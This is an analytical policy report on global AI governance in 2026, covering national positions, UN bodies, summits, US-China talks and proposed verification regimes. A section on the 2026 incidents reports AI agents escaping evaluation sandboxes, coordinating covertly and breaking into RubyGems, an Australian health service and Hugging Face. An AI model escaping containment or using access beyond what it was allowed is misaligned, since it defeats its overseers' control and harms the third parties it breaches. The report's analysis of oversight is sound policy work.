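Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out the American position at a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", President Trump's new word for AI. Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reports that he saw no reason to pause development and told other governments to legislate for their own people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* says he supported international dialogue as long as it didn't lead to global governance.

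In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration gives its reasons, objecting to burdensome regulation, to codes of conduct that promote values at odds with American ones, and to Chinese companies' attempts to shape technical standards. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, concludes that the administration would prefer to set standards in practice by getting other countries to adopt American chips and models.

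Part of the disagreement is about facts. In September 2025 Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS. Trump has dismissed AI risks as a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), and says the United States leads China "by a lot". A government that puts the risk of extinction near zero and expects to win has little reason to make concessions for a deal, whatever its values.

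Washington leaves some room for cooperation on specific harms. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June 2026 that the administration was highly sceptical of supranational bodies but saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* quotes him as saying the administration hadn't yet decided how to proceed. By late September the administration had also agreed to exchange warnings of serious AI incidents with China.

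The American position has also changed quickly. As CSIS recounts, the first Trump administration endorsed international principles on AI in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and the Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. American values can't have changed much in so short a time. The change of president and the value of the American lead in AI are better explanations, but only the first makes a reversal likely after the next election.

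The administration doesn't apply its principle of national regulation consistently either. Nextgov reports that American officials have warned the European Union not to regulate AI further. The administration objects to other countries' rules when they constrain American companies, even if a national or European legislature wrote them.

### China

At the same Council meeting, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He wanted developing countries to have more say and a global framework to be set up soon. He also called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and said humans must always make the final decision on military uses. He attacked exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides on technology, and promoted the World AI Cooperation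 Organization that China set up in Shanghai.

Much of this serves Chinese interests. Most UN members vote more like China than like the United States, so a system in which every state has an equal say would dilute American influence. CSIS makes the same point, and notes that China has attacked American technology export controls at the Council. A framework that guaranteed every country access to AI would weaken those controls. China's motives don't make its offer worthless, because a government that stands to gain from a UN system may have more reason to stick to it.

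Inspection would be the hardest test of China's support for a UN system, and Fu's speech didn't mention it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants governance based on sovereign equality and equal decision-making (*Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). Fu told the Council in December 2024 that a few countries shouldn't decide how to govern AI (China Daily, 2024). Beijing would therefore probably refuse inspectors who answered to the United States and its allies.

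China would also have reason to fear a count of its advanced chips. Washington could use the count to see how well its export controls were working and which loopholes to close. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would be awkward for China too, because Fu promotes open-source AI and Chinese companies have won users around the world by releasing their models openly.

China accepts some international inspection. It admits chemical weapons inspectors to its factories, and in 2002 it became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force, although its protocol requires much less of it than of states without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement modelled on these would have mixed teams of inspectors, equal access to American laboratories and tests that didn't reveal a model's weights. Beijing might ask for looser export controls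 in return. No Chinese official has publicly offered such a deal.

### The European Union

The European Union's position is clearest in its AI Act of 2024, which requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The rules also apply to American and Chinese companies, so the EU already has some of the legal power that the UN lacks. But the Act doesn't cover military or national security uses, and it gives the EU little power over a model that a company trains in California and never offers in Europe.

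European governments want international rules partly to close that gap. France chaired the September meeting, where its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). France argued that AI makes it easier to get knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would bring AI within the Security Council's remit, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains.

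They also want to compete. President Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and models, and that France would take part in the frontier race, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He wants Europe to be able to audit models itself "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". If several regions followed his advice, more states could build frontier AI, and an agreement to limit it would need more signatories.

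### Developing countries

Developing countries mostly ask for access to AI and a say in the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that these countries can't be reduced to users of technology designed elsewhere, or to recipients of standards they had little part in writing. In 2025, the Group of 77 similarly asked the Global Dialogue to deal with gaps in computing infrastructure and skills.

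Poorer countries' priorities reflect what they could gain from AI. The Straits Times cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade. To a government with few data centres and many poor citizens, a limit on frontier AI may look like another way for rich countries to keep an advantage. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, access to civil technology could be one condition of these countries' support.

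Developing countries aren't a single bloc. India has a large software industry, and the Gulf states are buying advanced chips on a scale that most African countries can't afford. But developing countries tend to want governments to control expert bodies, while many Western states prefer independent experts chosen on merit. CSIS saw this disagreement in the talks over the Scientific Panel. The disagreement matters for safety because a panel whose members answer to governments would find it harder to report that one of those governments was running a dangerous project.

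### Russia

Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, told the September meeting that Western states have too much weight in the Security Council and might use it to impose their own approach to AI. He wanted to leave AI to specialised forums where states decide by consensus. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for human control of AI but said each state should decide what form that control takes. In October his superior, Vasily Nebenzya, said Russia saw no convincing grounds for new limits on military AI, according to Mosregtoday's *Небензя*.

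A consensus rule gives Russia a veto in any forum it joins, even where the UN Charter gives it none. Russia didn't insist on consensus in November, when it had enough votes to pass its own draft over Western opposition.

Russia isn't a leader in frontier AI, so an agreement on training the most capable models could probably start without it, but an agreement on nuclear weapons or pathogens couldn't. Russia has shown some flexibility. In early September, government experts in Geneva adopted by consensus a report on autonomous weapons, which Repkin praised. The report includes a working definition of these weapons and ways of keeping them under human control.

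### When rivals have agreed

The Cold War is the strongest evidence that states with opposed values can agree on survival. American and Soviet leaders disagreed about property, religion and who should govern, and each expected the other's system to fail. They still agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ban on biological weapons and limits on their own missiles.

They managed some of this with very little trust. Under the SALT I agreements of 1972, each side counted the other's missile launchers by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. The Soviet Union didn't accept regular inspections of its missile bases until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Satellites can spot large data centres, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous system or serving adverts. A first agreement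 on AI would be much easier if satellites could measure a model's capabilities.

Some senior Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on limits for AI through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao endorsed a set of red lines. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of this. In Venice that September, participants asked states to prepare for AI emergencies and fund verification research.

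These statements show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on a fairly detailed description of the danger. But most people who attend such meetings already worry about AI, and they don't have to give up a military advantage. The meetings may be most useful as preparation for later agreements between governments. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at the Pugwash conferences from 1957 and discussed how to detect nuclear tests years before their governments signed a partial test ban.

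Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked the Security Council for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments. The ban alone would add little for most governments, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids them to develop such weapons by any means. Requiring companies to test their models for this danger, and letting other states check the results, would add much more but be much harder to agree on.

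### The Shenzhen declaration

Xi, Putin and Trump issued the most recent agreement between the three powers, a four-point declaration, on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. Besides the nuclear dialogue, the leaders promised to reform the UN and produce more refined petroleum products, and they agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction.

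Fakti.bg's *Trump, Putin and Xi issue historic peace declaration* notes that the nuclear clause sets no date for talks. The clause also doesn't commit any of the three countries to remove warheads. At the meeting, Trump admitted that it is very difficult for a country to give up nuclear weapons once it has them, according to Diario Libre's *Declaración de Shenzhen* (2026). Still, the clause shows that three rivals can publicly name a shared danger while they disagree about much else.

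The clause on the court probably reflects a more definite common interest. None of the three countries belongs to the International Criminal Court, which has had a warrant out for Putin's arrest since 2023, and all three want their officials to be safe from it. This is discouraging for anyone who wants strong international inspectors, because the clause rests on "the principle of state consent", which a government could also use to turn away an AI inspector.

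The declaration doesn't mention AI, as Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) also points out. The omission has little significance, because Washington and Beijing had agreed two months earlier to discuss AI between themselves, and neither needs Russia for that. But it does mean nobody can cite Shenzhen as a step towards an AI treaty.

### Common interests and shared phrases

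Governments often agree on a phrase, such as "human control", because each can interpret it differently. Xi told Trump in September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and Repkin used the same words for Russia's policy of leaving the details to each state. AI scientists use "losing control" in another sense, to mean that a system's own developers can't stop it.

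One way to tell whether two governments share an interest, and not just wording, is to ask them separately whether specific acts would break their agreement and see if their answers mostly match. They might both condemn an AI system that launches a missile by itself but disagree about one that chooses the target and gives an officer ten seconds to object.

| Shared phrase | What it leaves open | What would show a common interest |
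|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war must never be fought | Which weapons or plans would change | Dated talks, and advance notice of missile tests among all three |
| AI must stay under human control | Whether this covers weapons, frontier models or both, and who judges | An agreed list of systems that neither side will build |
| Nobody should use AI to make biological weapons | Which models need testing, and who sees the results | Shared tests that companies must run before releasing a model |
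| The UN needs reform | Whether it should do more or less | An agreed budget, or an amendment that all five permanent members ratify |

What a government gives up to keep a promise is another guide to what it values. Any government can promise not to do what it never planned to do, so a promise is stronger evidence if it delays a valuable project or exposes a secret. But this test is imperfect, because the ban on biological weapons was worth having even though Nixon gave up little by accepting it.

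A government's behaviour before any agreement may be the most reliable evidence of how much it fears losing control of an AI system. If it is afraid, it should already be limiting its own most dangerous projects, or at least paying for research on how to control them, without waiting for its rival. If it does neither, its speeches abroad probably don't reflect much fear. A government that does take precautions may still refuse a treaty because it thinks the other side will cheat, in which case the obstacle is verification.

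The exchange of incident warnings between the United States and China could soon provide a small test of whether they have a common interest. A government loses nothing by reporting a rival's accident. If either one promptly reports a serious failure in one of its own laboratories that it could still have kept secret, that would be better evidence of a common interest than anything in the Shenzhen declaration.

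## AI diplomacy from 2023 to 2026, inside and outside the UN

Governments have tried to deal with AI together in about a dozen ways since 2023. Some of these efforts belong to the UN, some to coalitions of states, and one, the exchange of warnings between Washington and Beijing, to the two rivals alone. Because they all concern the same technology in the same few years, they can be used to compare venues. But governments choose where to take a problem, so the comparison is rough. If they bring easy questions to the UN and keep the ones they care about for smaller meetings, the UN will look weak whatever its merits.

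### The AI summits and the testing institutes

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, that signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. In the non-binding declaration, they agreed to identify shared risks from frontier AI, study those risks together and develop policies at home.

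The summit also had more practical results. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models. The participants also backed a scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out six months later.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans and to say at what level of risk they would stop developing a model. One of them, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. Governments agreed to link their institutes in a network, which first met that November with nine countries and the European Union as members. The institutes have since tested models together, including AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). This work helps establish facts, the first of the five tasks. But the institutes depend heavily on what companies choose to show them, and China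 isn't in the network.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. A year later, the United States signed the declaration of the New Delhi summit. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that 86 countries signed and that India delayed the text by a day to collect more signatures. The declaration proposes a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) describes the commons as voluntary and non-binding.

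Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the American signature was a bad sign because it suggested that AI companies liked the agenda. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and hoped that countries would build binding ones on them.

The number of signatories tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, partly because the summits focused less on the danger that had led Britain to start them. The first summit, at Bletchley, was about dangerous frontier models, while the New Delhi declaration is mostly about skills, energy use and access to AI. On security, it states that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Neither declaration required anything of its signatories, so the summits did not gain members by relaxing obligations.

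### The UN's advisory body, panel and Dialogue

In October 2023 Guterres appointed 39 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to advise him on AI. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. The advisers proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund to help poorer countries. They considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet.

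The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue grew out of those proposals. The Panel summarises existing research on what AI can do and what harm it might cause. It covers only civilian uses, and its yearly report must be relevant to policy without recommending specific policies. The Panel could therefore report that a kind of model is dangerous but not recommend banning it. Its members serve three-year terms. They can't compel a company to hand over data.

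The United States went along when the General Assembly created the Panel without a vote in August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Panel went ahead over American objections because no country has a veto in the Assembly, whereas the United States could have vetoed an inspectorate that needed the Security Council's approval. American opposition can still make the Panel's work harder, because American companies hold much of the information it needs.

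The Panel presented its first yearly report in July 2026, but its later brief on AI agents is a better test of how it handles a fast-moving danger. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Panel described, as the Assembly opened in September, how a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked another company two months earlier. OpenAI and two outside research groups had already made most of the facts public in August reports. The Panel added an account from scientists appointed by the Assembly, including some from countries with no AI institute. The brief was also much quicker than the yearly report, though two months is far too slow for an emergency.

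The Panel held its second meeting alongside the Bridgetown summit in November, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). The Panel prepared a paper for the summit on testing in local languages. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that Vukosi Marivate, a Panel member from the University of Pretoria, said models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. This matters for safety because a model tested only in English may behave differently in Yoruba, and laboratories in California have little reason to check.

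The Global Dialogue produces even less that looks like a rule. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes months of consultations, two days of meetings in Geneva in July, and an 18-page summary that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. The theme that stood out was protecting children from AI, a good cause that nearly every government can support but that has little to do with existential risk.

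The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. The Center thinks universality gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on substance. It sees the months between sessions as decisive. That seems right, because two days a year is not enough time to agree even on what counts as an AI incident.

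### The AI incidents of 2026

AI agents being tested caused several security breaches in the spring and summer of 2026. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were involved in a May breach at RubyGems, a library of software packages. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

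The largest breach was in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, cites a count of about 17,600 agent actions over five days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during similar tests.

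These events clearly influenced the diplomacy that followed. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that the leaders of Norway and Finland cited the Hugging Face attack when they proposed international controls in September. France convened the Security Council to discuss the subject that same week. Two days later, and within eleven weeks of the attack, the United States and China agreed to warn each other of serious incidents.

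The calendar partly explains this diplomacy, though. World leaders meet at the UN every September, and Xi's visit to Washington fell in the same week. Interest in AI had also been growing for years. Leaders or ministers mentioned it in 128 of the 194 speeches at this year's General Debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. The incidents probably had more effect on what governments discussed than on whether they held talks.

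The breaches are mixed evidence that a crisis produces rules. They had a clear cause, got worldwide attention and led to new proposals, but they did fairly little damage, and none has yet led to a binding international rule.

The breaches pose a harder problem for most of the proposals because the Hugging Face attack and the Australian intrusion both came out of work inside OpenAI, before any release to customers. Mandatory tests before a model goes on sale wouldn't have prevented them, since the agents were escaping from testing. A rule that addressed such breaches would have to cover how companies contain their own experiments, which means checking what goes on inside a laboratory.

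### The Security Council on 23 September

The Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023 and has returned to it several times since. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece said in a joint statement that AI has implications for peace and security. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, notes that the four countries avoided taking a position on how to govern AI because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have a role.

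The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the risk that people lose control of them. Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, briefed the Council alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. He said the agents' actions "would be crimes if committed by a human", and called for governments to license frontier AI. He also said the companies had claimed they would slow down if they could, and argued that they can, despite competition.

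The briefers did agree that AI incidents should be reported. Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting system. According to Xinhua, Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, accurate reporting, common ways to measure what models can do, and secure channels for sharing newly found weaknesses. The Norwegian and Finnish proposal, the US-China deal and Guterres's later plan all include some kind of incident reporting. Incident reporting is popular because it costs little and doesn't require anyone to stop doing anything. But if each group writes its own definition, a company could have to report the same event to one government and not to another.

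The Council took no decision. It could have ordered every state to make its companies report escapes, using the method of Resolution 1540, but nobody expected the Council to try because the United States openly opposed global governance of AI. At a wider debate on technology on 24 November, Guterres urged members to agree on safety baselines for frontier AI and on methods to verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) adds that he wants AI companies held to account as makers of aircraft and medicines are.

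### The Bridgetown summit

A day earlier, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, had held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks that would be open to every country and have independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

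Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, described the framework as a structure that countries can use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation (HeadTopics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). Guterres wants common terms and comparable assessments rather than a single model for every country, so that one country can understand another's test results (WAM, 2026). That would help establish facts and, to a small extent, set rules. It wouldn't verify or enforce anything unless governments gave powers to the "independent oversight", and nobody has yet described what those powers would be.

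The summit's closing document is a political appeal. Berliner Zeitung found no firm financial promises in it and no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres hopes for about $3 billion in initial pledges to a fund that would help poorer countries use and test AI, but the document names no donors. The participants also proposed regional pools of advanced chips to give some computing power to countries that can't afford a data centre. The organisers left out military AI.

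Guterres won't be in office to press governments to meet his deadline. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that he said he would recommend the framework to his successor. A new Secretary-General would have under eleven months to win over governments that didn't set the deadline.

Mottley had more concrete ideas. She thinks a laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. She also wants her government to buy AI systems only on the condition that it can switch them off. A small country could write both demands into its contracts without waiting for a treaty, though a seller might decide the Barbadian market isn't worth the trouble.

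### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration resumed discussions of AI with China in September 2026, during a round of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as candid and constructive. A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

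The deal is narrow. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* points out that neither government's announcement mentions chip exports or the copying of American models by Chinese companies, two of the worst disputes between them. The two governments also did not agree to slow down AI development. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), Trump told reporters after the summit that he would rather keep American AI separate, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

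The channel's usefulness depends on who would answer a warning, what counts as an incident and what each government should do afterwards. Neither government had published these details by mid-November. In the most important case, an escaped American AI agent gets into sensitive Chinese infrastructure. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying it's unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this wasn't a deliberate attack. A phone call would help only if Beijing already had some way to check Washington's explanation.

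The two governments seem to want different things from the dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state media commentary, proposes a common scale of risks, agreed deadlines for reporting incidents, and consequences for a side that fails to report. It also calls for giving more countries a voice. The commentary does not bind Chinese negotiators, but if they do ask for consequences, they will be seeking a stronger agreement than the American one.

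After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This is wider than the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, but also vaguer, because one officer approving a thousand targets an hour would satisfy it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* notes that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips in the same week. The two governments can evidently cooperate on one part of AI while they fight over another.

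Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, a sharp change from his position in September. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), and he may have meant only the promise about military operations.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place. Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话,下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from the fifth task, acting in an emergency, to the second, setting rules.

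### Coalitions without the two leading powers

The Norwegian and Finnish call on frontier AI came together quickly. According to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, said his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, agreed by text message within ten minutes. Støre and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, published the two-page call on 21 September with the backing of 22 states. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it.

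The signatories want companies to test frontier models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to evaluate them properly. They want governments to report serious incidents to each other. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI crosses a dangerous threshold. They don't ask anyone to slow down AI development. The text covers four of the five tasks, but none is yet being carried out under it.

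The new institution's sponsors haven't settled whether it should belong to the UN. Stubb personally prefers something like the IAEA, inside the UN system, but he would keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN label. Støre mentioned the G7 and G20, two groups of large economies that he finds more focused.

Neither the United States nor China has signed. Christopher Painter, a former American cyber diplomat, told Politico that efforts without the United States can have only limited effect because so many of the laboratories are there (quoted in Digi24's *SUA resping „controlul global” al inteligenței artificiale*). The coalition also launched without France, Italy and Poland, three large members of the European Union.

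President Macron said in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Developers' signatures give it an advantage over a statement by governments alone. Its principles are not binding, but Macron suggested enforcing them by letting companies into a market only if they accept the call.

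That suggestion is the best answer to Painter. Most of the countries in these coalitions buy AI instead of building it, which gives them some power over the companies that sell it. If the European Union and thirty other countries refused untested models, companies that ignored them would lose a great deal of revenue. But like the EU's AI Act, this approach wouldn't cover military projects or models that a company uses only internally, and the July attack came from inside a company.

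The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from both the UN and the European Union, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on the first day. It binds states that have ratified it once it enters into force. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't require states to apply it to national security activities, and a government could comply fully with it and still build an uncontrollable AI system.

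### Supply-chain blocs and company promises

Some of the new groupings are meant more to help their members compete over AI than to govern it. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea and Singapore to make their supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China. It currently performs none of the five tasks, though a group that controls the supply of advanced chips could enforce an agreement by refusing to sell to a country that breaks it. For now, it mainly gives Beijing another reason to think that American partnerships exist to hold China back.

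Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. China presents it as a way to spread AI skills to developing countries and align national rules. Those aims overlap a lot with the UN's programmes, and they concern setting rules rather than verification or emergencies. If two blocs formed with separate standards, a later global agreement could be harder to reach because countries would already have invested in one system or the other.

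The Trump administration's main domestic AI safety measure is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

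Still, the outside auditors would be a form of verification, and no UN body has anything similar for AI. An auditor that an American company pays might reassure American investors, but Chinese officials have no reason to believe its reports. Mutual inspection is hard to arrange even between two companies in the same city under the same laws. The Center for AI Safety relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI came close this year to a deal to stress-test each other's models but did not conclude it.

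### Whether the other venues have done better

| Venue | Who takes part | Result so far | Binding? | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts appointed by the Assembly | A yearly report and shorter briefs | No | Establishing facts |
| Global Dialogue | Open to every UN member | An 18-page summary by the co-chairs | No | None yet; a forum for setting rules |
| Security Council, 23 September | 15 members, including both AI powers | A briefing | No, though the Council could bind everyone | None yet |
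| Bridgetown summit | Officials, companies and scientists | A call to action | No | None yet; plans for facts and rules |
| AI summits | 28 countries in 2023, 86 in 2026 | Declarations and company promises | No | Setting voluntary rules |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its start | Joint tests of models | No | Establishing facts |
| US-China dialogue | Two states | A warning channel with no published terms | No | Acting in an emergency |
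| Norwegian-Finnish call | 32 states and the European Commission | A two-page proposal | No | None yet |
| Paris Call | 18 leaders of countries and 11 AI leaders | Principles | No | Setting voluntary rules |
| White House accord | The US government and six companies | Promises of controls and auditors | No | Setting voluntary rules |

Critics say the UN produces only talk, and judging by the last three years, they are mostly right. The Dialogue produced a summary, the Council meeting produced nothing, and the Bridgetown meeting produced an appeal for money that nobody has pledged. The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons, which began long before these meetings, have just been extended again, to 2028. But the second-to-last column of the table shows that the record outside the UN is almost as bad. Governments and companies have signed many documents, but apart from the Council of Europe's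 convention, hardly any would oblige them to do anything.

Venues outside the UN have moved faster. The scientists who began work after Bletchley had an interim report within six months, while the UN took almost three years from appointing its advisers to publishing the Panel's first report. Bengio had a leading role in both efforts. Norway and Finland launched their call within a few weeks, and Washington and Beijing agreed on their warning channel within days of their first exchange. But it is easy to overrate the speed of an announcement. Nearly eight weeks after the warning channel was announced, nobody outside the two governments knew who would answer it.

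Venues outside the UN do better work than those inside it on only two tasks. National institutes can test AI models themselves, while the Scientific Panel has to rely on other people's research. In an emergency, a direct line between the two leading AI powers is more useful than a Security Council meeting. No venue inside or outside the UN can check whether a government is hiding a dangerous project, or punish it for doing so.

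Agreements outside the UN have not been more stable. The United States signed at Bletchley, refused in Paris and signed again in New Delhi, while its AI safety institute changed its name and priorities. Small groups depend heavily on the current policy of their largest member. The UN process has continued despite American opposition, although that may be because it requires so little of the United States.

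Defenders of the UN can argue that it includes countries missing from other initiatives, which is a better argument than speed or stability. Most of the 118 countries that belonged to none of the seven initiatives outside the UN in 2024 were poor. Gill points out that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. An escaped AI agent can copy itself to a server in any of these countries, and a country with no response team can't contain it. The country least able to contain an agent may therefore be one that a small group of governments wouldn't think of inviting.

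Critics can fairly reply that, as long as the fund has no money, a seat in Geneva doesn't give a poor country a response team, and 111 newcomers listening to speeches make nobody safer. But that doesn't justify leaving those countries out, and none of the outside groups has offered to pay for the teams. The US-China channel also leaves countries out. It provides for a warning to Beijing if an American model gets loose, but not to Canberra, although the first government agency known to have been hacked by a rogue AI was Australian.

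## Proposed replacements

Researchers, company heads and a few officials have proposed arrangements that might expose a government's secret, dangerous AI project, and others meant to make such a project too risky to start. The proposals range from a stronger UN to mutual threats of sabotage with no institution. Nearly all the detailed ones concern AI.

| Design | First members | Who decides | How members check compliance | How it starts |
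|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN-centred system | All UN members | The General Assembly, then the parties to new conventions | Regular reviews of what countries and companies report | An Assembly resolution |
| AI agency with a chips agreement | The countries that dominate chip supply | Not settled, but exporters control access to chips | A chip registry, then audits of data centres | National AI institutes and existing export controls |
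| US–China treaty | The United States and China | Both must agree | Inspectors, chip tracking and each side's own intelligence | Joint pledges that grow into a treaty |
| Deterrence | The United States and China, perhaps Russia | Each state alone | Spying, and inspections later | Threats, with no treaty |
| Coalition of democracies | The United States and its allies | Informal agreement | Intelligence and enforcement of export controls | Coordinated policy, with no treaty |
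| Single project | The United States and allied democracies | Votes in proportion to shares | Tight security inside, a ban on rival projects outside | A treaty among a few founders |
| Regime complex | Different for each body | Different for each body | Different for each body | It has already begun |
| World authority | Every state | A world legislature | Its own inspectors and police | A rewritten Charter or a new constitution |

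### A UN-centred system

The fullest recent plan for keeping the UN in charge is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing organisation. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent and several Western universities.

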